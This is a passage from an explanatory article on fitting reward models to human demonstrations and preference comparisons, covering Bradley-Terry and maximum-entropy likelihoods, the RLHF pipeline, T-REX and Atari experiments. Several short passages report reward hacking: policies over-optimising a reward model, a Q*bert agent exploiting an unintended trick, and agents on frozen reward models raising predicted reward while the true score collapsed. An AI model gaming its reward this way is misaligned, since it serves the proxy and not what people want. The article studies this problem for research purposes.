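# Learning a reward model from demonstrations and preference comparisons together

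## How demonstrations and comparisons each become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In chess, the rules supply the reward by defining who wins. Most of what people want from a robot or a chatbot, such as considerate driving or a helpful answer, has no such rule, so engineers fit a reward model to evidence from people. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in a behaviour or a response and returns a score. The agent then trains to raise that score.

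Demonstrations and comparisons are two common forms of evidence about what people want. A demonstration is a behaviour or response that an expert produces as an example. A comparison is a judgment that one of two behaviours or responses is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite reply that gives a reason and promises a new date. The comparison records that this reply is better than a curt one that tells the professor to deal with it.

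Researchers have fitted rewards to demonstrations and comparisons together since at least 2018, according to the literature review in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). Combining them requires assumptions about how people's choices depend on the reward, and there is a standard assumption for each kind of evidence.

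### Responses and trajectories

The agent's policy is a function that maps each situation to a probability for each available action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which produces a response y to a prompt x with probability π(y | x). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the usual setup treats the whole response as one action, which earns one score and does not affect the next prompt. R(x, y) denotes that score, shortened to R(y) when the prompt stays the same.

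A robot or game-playing agent takes many actions in a row, and each action changes the situation it faces next. The resulting sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. A person can demonstrate a trajectory by steering the robot, or compare two trajectories by watching a clip of each. The return scores a trajectory, just as R(x, y) scores a response. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes language generation in the same terms. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text, so only the reward is unknown.

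### The likelihood of a comparison

Suppose a rater perceives the reward of each response with some random error, and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the probability of each choice has a simple form:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance.

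Training minimises the average of −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)) over the recorded comparisons. Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a strength equal to the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong winner. This strength is 0.12 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points and 0.88 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by 2 points. In the common design that Lambert describes, the reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top that converts the internal state at the last token into a number. Practitioners usually make a single pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting.

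Giving each response a single reward puts the responses in one consistent ranking, but a group's preferences may not form one. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three raters and three responses. Each rater ranks the responses consistently, but a two-to-one majority prefers the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, even though every rater had a clear favourite.

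### The likelihood of a demonstration

Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines it as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's behaviour. But too many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Experts also make mistakes, so a method that requires their behaviour to be optimal may find no sensible reward.

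Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by making the expert's behaviour random in a particular way. In the notation for responses, their model is:

p(y | x) = exp(R(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(R(x, y′)) over every possible response y′

Under the maximum entropy model, responses with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability by e, about 2.7. The model gets its name because, of the many distributions that match the average features of the demonstrated behaviour, it has the most entropy, meaning that it adds no preference beyond what the match requires.

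Their test case was taxi driving. They collected GPS traces from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and learned a reward over features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route covered an average of 79% of the distance the driver actually took, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The setting was nearly deterministic, because a driver who chooses to turn left almost always does. When chance affects the outcome of an action, the formula needs a correction. Maximum causal entropy IRL includes that correction and was the most popular formulation when Gleave and Toyer wrote.

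Fitting the reward means maximising the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, and each demonstration contributes

log p(y | x) = R(x, y) − log Z(x)

The first term raises the score of the demonstrated response, and the second lowers the score of every response in proportion to its current probability. Without the second term, raising all scores together would improve the fit indefinitely, making it meaningless.

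That second term also makes demonstrations awkward to use, because Z(x) sums over everything the expert could have done. On a road network, the number of routes grows exponentially with their length, but many routes pass through the same intersection and have the same possible continuations from there. Ziebart and colleagues used this in a recursion that works backwards from the destination. For speed, they also restricted the taxi experiment to a smaller class of reasonably good routes. The same recursion doesn't save computation for text, because two different openings never lead to the same state. Llama 3, Meta's language model, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so it has roughly 5 × 10^510 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens.

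Sampling is the standard way to avoid computing Z(x) directly. The gradient of log Z(x) is an average over responses drawn from p(y | x), so we can estimate it from a manageable number of responses sampled from a policy trained on the current reward. Each update raises the demonstration's score and lowers the sampled responses' scores. The policy must be updated whenever the reward changes, because p(y | x) changes too, and samples from an outdated policy lower the scores of the wrong responses.

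The comparison model is the demonstration model restricted to two responses. If only y₁ and y₂ are allowed, Z(x) in the formula for p(y | x) has two terms, and the probability of choosing y₁ becomes σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), which is Bradley-Terry. Zeng and colleagues use this to treat a comparison as a choice between two responses and a demonstration as a choice among all possible responses. The likelihood assumes that the demonstrator weighed every possible response, even though a demonstrator, unlike a rater, is not shown all the options.

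### The constant and the scale

Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities don't change either. In the demonstration model, the numerator and Z(x) both grow by a factor of e^5, which cancels. Therefore neither demonstrations nor comparisons can determine the additive constant, which may differ between prompts. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) restate the corresponding theorem for trajectories: with unlimited comparisons and a rater who sees everything, the choice probabilities determine returns up to an additive constant.

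This is harmless for training a policy, since the best response stays the best, but it matters to anyone who reads the scores directly. A score of 7 on one prompt and 3 on another does not show that the first response is better, or even that it is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly notes that a single Bradley-Terry score is not a probability of being correct, and that uses such as safety gating need a separate calibration step.

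The data do fix the scale of the reward, but only once someone has assumed how noisy the person's choices are. In their general form, both likelihoods multiply the reward by a rationality coefficient β, which measures how reliably a person's choices follow the reward. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses such a coefficient for an annotator's commitment, where 1 is the ideal annotator and 0 is one who labels at random. The choices reveal only the product of β and the reward, so doubling the reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. The formulas above set β to 1, mainly as a convention for choosing the reward's units.

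Skalse and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, a rater whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model reveals more about the reward than a rater who never errs. A perfect rater reveals only the order of the options, so any positive rescaling of the reward fits equally well, while a noisy rater's error rate also shows how close two options are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and Lang and colleagues state that this form is false in practice. The order of two learned rewards is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gap between them.

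### One prompt, three responses

In a small example of both fits, one prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. Ten experts each write a demonstration. Six write A, three write B and one writes C. Ten raters each compare A with B, and eight prefer B.

When each response has its own free score, the maximum-entropy likelihood of the demonstrations is highest where the model's probabilities for A, B and C equal their observed shares, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The rewards are the logarithms of those shares plus a constant. Setting R(A) = 0 fixes the constant and gives R(B) = log(0.3 / 0.6) = −0.69 and R(C) = log(0.1 / 0.6) = −1.79. B has one third of the combined probability of A and B (0.3 out of 0.9).

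The Bradley-Terry likelihood of the comparisons is highest when σ(R(B) − R(A)) = 0.8, which makes R(B) higher than R(A) by log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. No comparison involves C, so R(C) does not appear in the loss and any value fits equally well.

| Evidence | R(A) | R(B) | R(C) | Probability of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | 0 | −0.69 | −1.79 | 0.33 |
| Comparisons alone | 0 | 1.39 | any value | 0.80 |

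The numbers are based on β = 1 for everyone. With β = 2 for the raters, the same eight wins would imply a gap of 0.69 instead of 1.39, though B would still be ahead. A neural reward model would also score C, since it outputs a number for any text. That score would depend on how much C resembles other responses in the training data and on the network's starting weights.

### The usual language-model pipeline

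Developers of language models have long collected both demonstrations and comparisons, but have mostly used them for different purposes. The classic recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established this recipe, used about 10,000 demonstrations in the first stage, comparisons on 33,000 prompts in the second, and 31,000 prompts in the third.

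The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the demonstrations by maximising log π(y | x). The sum over all responses causes no difficulty at this point, because a language model's token probabilities add up to one by construction. The second stage fits a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. In the third, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

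the average of R(x, y) over the policy's own responses − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses from the current policy, where the reference policy π_ref is normally the SFT model. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and optimising against it without restriction will produce responses that score well without being good. Most papers write the weight λ as β, which reward learning also uses for a person's reliability.

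The objective has an exact solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / λ). This is the maximum-entropy formula again, now weighted by the reference policy. In the example, SFT produces a policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the comparison reward and λ = 1, the factor for B is e^1.39 ≈ 4, so the odds of B against A rise from 1:2 to 2:1. C's probability depends on a score that isn't based on any rater's judgment. The policy produces C about 5% of the time if the reward model gives it a 0, and 53% of the time if the reward model gives it a 3.

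The scale of the reward also matters at this stage. Halving λ has the same effect as doubling every reward, and either change would move the odds of B against A to 8 to 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that when the reward is weighted heavily relative to the penalty, a small difference between two rewards can shift a lot of probability, so minor errors in the reward model become large errors in the policy.

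In this recipe, the demonstrations affect the final policy through π_ref and the weights from which training starts, but the reward model's loss contains no demonstration term. Zeng and colleagues ask why, given that demonstrations also have a usable reward likelihood. One reason is surely that this likelihood requires a sum over all responses, which SFT avoids. Another is that comparisons are cheaper to collect when a reward model needs a lot of data, since people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, as Sun and van der Schaar observe. Tülu 3, a later open model whose training Lambert describes, still used its demonstrations to train the policy rather than a reward model. Its training used about a million demonstrations, most of them written by other language models, followed by about a million comparisons and a round of reinforcement learning on automatically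 checkable problems.

Demonstrations and comparisons can be combined in several ways. The simplest converts demonstrations into comparison labels, marking each demonstration as better than a response sampled from the policy, and trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the enlarged set. A Bayesian method learns a prior over rewards from the demonstrations and updates it with the comparisons. Developers of language models more often train a checkpoint on demonstrations and initialise the reward model from its weights. A joint objective fits one reward to both sources by adding their log-likelihoods, with a source weight w on the demonstrations. Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, can include a demonstration term in the policy's loss.

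## What each source can tell you that the other cannot

Collecting both demonstrations and comparisons is worth the expense only if each provides information about the reward that the other lacks. Most of the difference between them comes from the options the person can choose from.

### Choosing from everything, from two, or from N

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the choice model behind both likelihoods to other kinds of feedback, such as switching a robot off. If people never err, a comparison implies that the winner's reward is at least as high as the loser's. Under the same assumption, a demonstration implies that its reward is at least as high as that of everything else the person could have done, because the model treats it as a choice from all those options.

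In the example with responses A, B and C, there are six possible rankings. If an expert who never makes mistakes writes A, two rankings remain possible, because B and C could come in either order. If a rater who never makes mistakes prefers A to B, three remain. With 100 responses, one such demonstration shows that the chosen response is better than each of the other 99, but not how those 99 rank against each other. Comparisons can supply that order, though 100 responses make 4,950 pairs.

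Experts who sometimes err also reveal a little about how the worse options rank. The fit to ten demonstrations ranked B above C because three experts wrote B and one wrote C. But this evidence becomes rarer as experts become more reliable. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, −1 and −2 and the experts' rationality coefficient is 5, B appears about once in 150 demonstrations and C about once in 22,000.

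Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about which options a demonstrator considered can make the inferred reward worse. If the experts who wrote A never thought of B, their demonstrations still count as evidence against B in the likelihood.

Best-of-N selection lies between demonstrations and comparisons. A model generates N responses and a labeller picks the best, which implies that the labeller prefers it to each of the other N − 1. With N = 2 this is an ordinary comparison, and as N grows it approaches a demonstration, except that the model supplies the options. Developers usually keep only the best response and one other from each set, either a random loser or the worst one.

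Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out which reward a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs when the labeller always picks the response with the highest true reward. Their cleanest case pairs the winner with a fresh sample from the same model. The learned reward is then

R(y) = log(probability that y wins a best-of-N draw / probability that the model produces y) + a constant

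When no single response is very likely, this is close to (N − 1) · log F(y) plus a constant, where F(y) is the fraction of the model's responses that y matches or beats. The order of the rewards is correct, but the gaps depend on N and on the model that generated the responses. The best possible response scores 0.69 higher than a median one when N = 2 and 4.85 higher when N = 8, however large the true difference is. When the loser comes from the same N candidates, as it usually does, the formula is only approximate, but it becomes more accurate as N grows.

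A larger N also leaves too few comparisons between mediocre responses. Both responses in a pair come from the worse half of the model's output only if all N candidates do, which happens in 1 in 4 draws at N = 2 and 1 in 256 at N = 8. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when labels are plentiful and generating responses is the bottleneck.

### Behaviour that the policy never produces

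Developers most commonly build comparisons by sampling several responses from one model, as Pukdee and colleagues note. The comparisons then contain only the kinds of responses that model already produces. If it writes a certain kind of excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts, about two pairs in 10,000 will contain one, and the reward model's score for such answers will be mostly a guess. Demonstrations can supply these answers because an expert who knows one can write it directly.

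Random sampling can miss terrible behaviour too. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) fitted rewards in simulated grid worlds containing lava. The true reward weighted touching lava at −8 and distance from the goal at −1. Randomly sampled pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, and many comparisons therefore gave no information about the largest penalty.

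Demonstrations can show good behaviour that the policy never samples, but they contain little information about how bad the alternatives are. Suppose the example had two more responses, D, which is dull but correct, and E, which is dangerously wrong. No expert writes either. If every response has its own free score, the maximum-entropy fit pushes both scores towards minus infinity, which gives no reason to prefer D. One comparison between D and E would separate them. Without it, a neural reward model can't be relied on to do so, because a dangerous answer can look a lot like a good one. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) cites evidence that reward models calibrated only on acceptable robot behaviour give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

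Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may steer the cup carefully around a laptop but forget to keep it away from a person nearby. The demonstrations then contain misleading evidence about how much distance from the person matters. A robot that treats this evidence as reliable wastes its first comparisons on correcting the mistake. Merker and colleagues instead detected which features the demonstrator had neglected, discarded the demonstrations' evidence about them, and used comparisons to learn how much they matter. Across 20 simulated settings, this method scored on average 13% higher than the standard one after five comparisons and 11% higher after ten.

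Answering comparisons was also less physically demanding than guiding a robot by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, twelve people who answered comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8, while a separate group of twelve who guided the robot rated it at 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for guiding, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

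A policy that imitates the demonstrator perfectly produces each response with the same probability as the demonstrator, so it earns the same average reward under any reward function. Matching the demonstrator is also the usual goal in theoretical work. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) gives guarantees for policies that may try several responses per prompt, but the guarantees still concern how many demonstrations a policy needs to match the demonstrator's value.

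Fitting a reward and then maximising it can do somewhat better. In the example, the reward fitted to the demonstrations ranks A first, and a policy that always writes A avoids the occasional C. This removes the experts' random slips, but not an error that most of them share. If B is the best response, as eight of the ten raters judged, more demonstrations from the same experts will only make the fitted reward more certain to rank A first.

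Ranking information can correct this because it shows which changes make behaviour better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, learns a reward from poor demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. For most of their eight Atari games, they took 12 demonstrations from an agent at successive points early in its training and ranked them by true score. Because 12 demonstrations yield only 66 ordered pairs, they cut thousands of pairs of short clips from them to get enough training data. They labelled the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as better, although it was sometimes the worse of the two. They hid the on-screen score, trained a neural reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, and trained a new agent on the learned reward.

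| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. The imitation method, which copied behaviour from the same demonstrations, did worse than the average demonstration in every game. The scores are the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower.

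T-REX could learn from imperfect rankings. In a simulated hopping task, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. Brown and colleagues also replaced the true Atari rankings with majority votes from crowd workers. The votes agreed with the true order on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. On the simulated robots, ranking demonstrations by when they occurred in the agent's training worked, in most cases, about as well as ranking them by score.

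Extrapolation works when the learned reward keeps rising with the true reward beyond the range of the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues checked this by scoring trajectories much better than any the reward model had seen. The two rewards agreed closely in five of the games that T-REX won, but not in Hero, where T-REX scored nothing. The agreement was also weaker on a simulated four-legged robot. With the better of two sets of demonstrations, the robot covered 7 units, compared with 55 in the best demonstration. Using demonstrations from novice human players, T-REX failed to beat the best human at Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman. Like Hero, these games require finding a way through a maze while pursuing several goals at once. Although I wouldn't call this pattern a law, it may arise because ranked failures can show that going faster is better, but not what to do in a room that no demonstration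 reached.

An agent can score well even if its learned reward is wrong. In Q*bert, the learned reward extrapolated poorly, yet the agent earned 32,346 points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. Someone without the true score can partly test the reward model by withholding the highest-ranked demonstrations from training and checking whether the model ranks them above the rest.

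### Whether comparisons make demonstrations redundant

In July 2026, Larian and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of feasible rewards than unlimited demonstrations. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so each inequality between the rewards of two trajectories rules out some weights. The feasible rewards are those whose weights satisfy every inequality.

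A perfect demonstration shows that one trajectory is at least as good as every other trajectory from the same starting state. A rater could make each of those judgments by comparing two trajectories, so the full set of comparisons contains all the information in the demonstrations. It also contains judgments that no perfect demonstration provides, such as which of two bad trajectories is worse, or which of two trajectories from different starting states is better.

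The conclusion assumes that nobody makes mistakes, that the reward is linear in features the learner already knows, and that raters can compare any two trajectories possible in the environment. Demonstrations, by contrast, imply inequalities only between trajectories that share a starting state. The appendix adds the condition that at least one comparison must rule out rewards that the demonstrations leave open. This condition nearly assumes the "strictly" part of the conclusion, though it will hold in most nontrivial environments.

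For language models, the least realistic assumption is that comparisons are available for every pair of answers. If raters see only the policy's samples, the dataset will have no comparisons between an expert's answer and the policy's.

Comparisons can also be insufficient when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one action leads to a certain, middling outcome, and another leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability. A rater who makes no errors can rank the three outcomes, but the ranking doesn't show whether the gamble is worth taking. An expert's choice between the two actions does. Skalse and colleagues show formally that in environments with chance, even unlimited comparisons without errors can be insufficient for finding the best policy. Larian and colleagues ran their experiments in environments without chance.

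The ranking of the two sources also reverses when the query budget is limited. Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random queries of each kind in a small grid world with two features, repeated this 100 times, and measured what fraction of possible weights remained feasible. Demonstrations left the smallest fraction at every budget. One demonstration ruled out most rewards, and comparisons came close only at 15 or more queries. They describe comparisons as overtaking demonstrations as the budget grows, but their measurements show no crossover.

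Counting queries gives a demonstration and a comparison equal weight, even if one takes much longer. In this grid world, one demonstration was worth very roughly 15 random comparisons, so comparisons would be the better choice if an expert took more than 15 times as long to give a demonstration as a rater took to compare a pair. This ratio will differ elsewhere, and it depends on the method for choosing pairs. According to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), ranking K responses takes on the order of K² log K comparisons if the pairs are random, but only K log K if each new pair depends on earlier answers. For 100 responses, seeing every pair at least once takes about 45,000 random draws, while an efficient sorting method needs several hundred comparisons.

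### How reliability changes the answer

Demonstrations lose their advantage when people choose unreliably. In an example with 100 routes, one has a reward of 2, the rest have 0, and only two, X and Y, could still be the good one. With a rationality coefficient of 1, a demonstrator picks one of the 98 irrelevant routes 92% of the time, while a rater who compares X with Y picks the right one 88% of the time. With a coefficient of 4, the demonstrator picks the good route 97% of the time, so one demonstration would be nearly conclusive evidence even if all 100 routes were still candidates, whereas a comparison would test only two.

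*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested both sources in simulated navigation tasks. When people were equally reliable at demonstrating and comparing, demonstrations were more informative at high reliability and comparisons at low reliability. People often aren't equally reliable at both. In a study with seven users, a deliberately slippery control interface made demonstrating hard, but the users compared trajectories almost perfectly. A fixed rule, such as starting with demonstrations and finishing with comparisons, is therefore risky, although Jeon and colleagues found that order best in the environments they tested.

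### When to collect both

Skalse and colleagues give a general test. Two sources complement each other if each can distinguish some pair of rewards that the other cannot, and the combination then leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. That test assumes unlimited data. With real budgets, the sources are likely to complement each other when:

- Experts can produce good behaviour that the policy almost never samples, while raters can judge the policy's common mistakes.
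- Demonstrators are competent but beatable, and raters can recognise an improvement that the demonstrators would not have produced.
- Demonstrators attend to some features and neglect others, and someone can target comparisons at the neglected ones.
- The reward model has to rank mediocre or harmful options, as well as identify the best one.
- Outcomes depend on chance, and experts' decisions show which risks are worth taking.

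One source is likely to be redundant when:

- The policy already produces responses as good as the experts', and raters have compared plenty of them. More demonstrations then add little.
- Demonstrators are so unreliable that most of their choices are uninformative, while raters can still answer well-chosen comparisons.
- Demonstrators are close to optimal and the aim is only to match them in the same environment. Comparisons then add little.
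- The available pairs don't differ in the feature that remains uncertain, so further comparisons of the same kind won't resolve it.

Sometimes neither demonstrations nor comparisons contain the missing information. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can fit different rewards that lead to different behavior in another. In that case, feedback from a second environment is more useful than a second kind of feedback from the first.

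## Turning demonstrations into comparison labels

The simplest way to combine demonstrations and preference comparisons is to pair each demonstration with a sample from the policy and label the demonstration as better, without asking a rater. We call such a pair a demonstration contrast and its label an automatic label.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested automatic labels on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They also trained the policy directly on the same demonstrations, and ran versions with and without automatic labels. Their results therefore show fairly well how the demonstrations affected the policy and how they affected the reward.

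### The Atari protocol

Raters who compare the clips of an untrained agent mostly see pairs of similar failures, and they supply only a few hundred bits of information per hour. The protocol was meant to fix both problems, and it has five steps:

1. Pretrain the policy to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy play, and cut its play into clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds each. A rater compares 500 random pairs of clips and may call a pair equal or reject it as impossible to compare.
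3. Optionally, add automatic labels. Pair each of those 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations, and mark the demonstration clip as the winner.
4. Train the reward model on all these pairs. Then train the policy on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
5. Repeat 500 times: let the policy play 100,000 steps to maximise the learned reward, collect comparisons of clips from that play, and update the reward model.

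A full run took 50 million steps and 6,800 comparisons, and shorter schedules used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons. All the automatic labels came from the policy's first attempts. These labels made up two thirds of the data for the first reward model, but 13% by the end of a full run.

In most runs, a program simulated the human rater by choosing the clip that earned more points. In other runs, human contractors compared the clips, and no automatic labels were used. The reward model received the screen with the score blanked out, and its loss allowed for a 10% chance that any label was random.

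The agent used Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward from each possible action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The demonstrations stayed in the agent's training data, and an extra loss term pushed the estimate for the demonstrator's action above those for all other actions by a fixed margin. The demonstrations therefore influenced the policy throughout training, even in runs where the reward model did not train on them.

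### Effects on the policy and on the reward

The first two columns of scores below show the demonstrator's average and the score after training on 6,800 simulated comparisons without demonstrations. The last column shows the score when demonstrations are also used to train the policy and automatic labels are also used to train the reward model.

| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons alone | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels |
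|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Using demonstrations only to train the policy already brought large gains in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. The first three are hard to explore, and a policy that starts by imitating an expert reaches places that random play does not. Raters then compare more varied clips, which indirectly helps the reward model. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, was enough for a significant improvement, and half did about as well as the full set.

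In Enduro, a racing game, the demonstrations hurt performance. The demonstrator was mediocre, and agents outscored them in every version of the experiment. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the loss term that favoured the demonstrator's actions, the Enduro score rose, but scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell. At least part of the harm in Enduro therefore came from training the policy to keep imitating a weaker player, rather than from a faulty reward.

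Adding automatic labels raised scores further in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They made no significant difference in most other games and lowered the score in Breakout. A good Breakout player tunnels through the brick wall and bounces the ball behind it, which the demonstrator never did.

Automatic labels mattered most in Private Eye. Without them, training on comparisons made the imitation-trained policy much worse. With them, the agent scored 52,000, compared with 42,500 for the same learning algorithm trained on the true score. A likely explanation is that most clips in this game contain no points. The simulated rater treats two such clips as equal, but automatic labeling still ranks the demonstration clip higher, so the agent is rewarded for going where the demonstrator went. Many of these labels are probably wrong if judged by points, but they encourage useful exploration.

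Ibarz and colleagues write in their abstract that the method beat imitation in seven games, but they report in their results that it did so in eight, all except Private Eye. Their discussion suggests that the abstract counts only the games in which about 1,000 comparisons were enough, while the eight seem to include games that needed more. They also count performance in two games, Pong and Enduro, as superhuman. The average score in Breakout was above the demonstrator's too, although scores varied widely between runs.

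### Human time and frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 comparisons per hour, so the full schedule takes about nine hours of human time. Recording the demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes per game. They found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. The reduction was larger in Q*bert, where 1,133 comparisons with demonstrations (about 3 hours of work) beat 6,800 without them (about 9 hours). These figures exclude the time it took the demonstrator, a professional game tester, to become good at the games.

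Agents trained on the simulated rater's labels usually did as well as those trained on human contractors' labels, or better. Human labels gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better results only in Beam Rider. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. The human rater in that game also marked down clips in which the character died, though dying costs no points, and the agent became passive.

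Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether the finished reward models could be reused. They froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents never did significantly better than the original ones, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. In those games, the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agents found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but the game did not.

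The original agents could find such loopholes too, but raters saw the resulting clips and marked them down, and the next update corrected the reward model. The frozen models were accurate mainly for the behaviour their training data covered. Training a new policy on a reward model of this kind should therefore include collecting more comparisons along the way.

### What an automatic label assumes

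An automatic label assumes that a rater would have preferred the demonstration. This can be wrong for a short clip even when the demonstrator plays much better than the policy. A random 1.7-second clip of expert play may show only waiting, while the policy's clip may show a lucky point.

A more serious problem appears as the policy improves. Suppose the developer pairs every demonstration with an independent sample from the policy, and each response has its own free score. Writing p(y) for the share of demonstrations equal to y, the Bradley-Terry fit is

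R(y) = log(p(y) / π(y)) + a constant

The reward depends on how much more often the demonstrators produce a response than the policy does. In the example with responses A, B and C, the experts' shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The fitted reward changes with the policy that supplies the samples:

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | R(A) | R(B) | R(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | −0.69 | −1.79 |
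| Imitates the experts | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained further on the comparisons | 0.32, 0.63, 0.05 | 0 | −1.39 | 0 |

Automatic labels recover the same reward as maximum-entropy IRL when demonstrations are compared with samples from a uniform policy. Once the policy matches the experts, a demonstration and a sample are equally likely to be the better one, so the labels are random and the fitted reward is constant.

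The third policy has also learned from the raters, who preferred B, and it now writes B more often than the experts do. Under new automatic labels, this improvement counts as an error. The labels put B 1.39 below A, exactly as far as the raters' comparisons put it above A. If the training set contained equal numbers of A–B pairs from each source, the reward model would score A and B the same, and the raters' information would be lost.

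Ibarz and colleagues limited this problem by generating automatic labels only once, from a policy that was still poor in most games. Another option is to pair demonstrations with deliberately bad behaviour. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, paired simulated demonstrations with random behaviour and found that this worked better than using other suboptimal behaviour. These labels are correct as long as the demonstrator does better than random play. But a neural reward model may learn only to recognise basic competence from them, since that is enough to distinguish demonstrations from random behaviour.

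Comparing a demonstration with a bad opponent also doesn't correct the reward model's scores for the policy's current behavior, so *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences* takes the opposite approach.

This 2024 method generates labels that rank stored data above the agent's own behaviour during training, so the reward model keeps learning about what the agent does. But the labels become less reliable as the agent improves.

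### Adversarial imitation with comparisons

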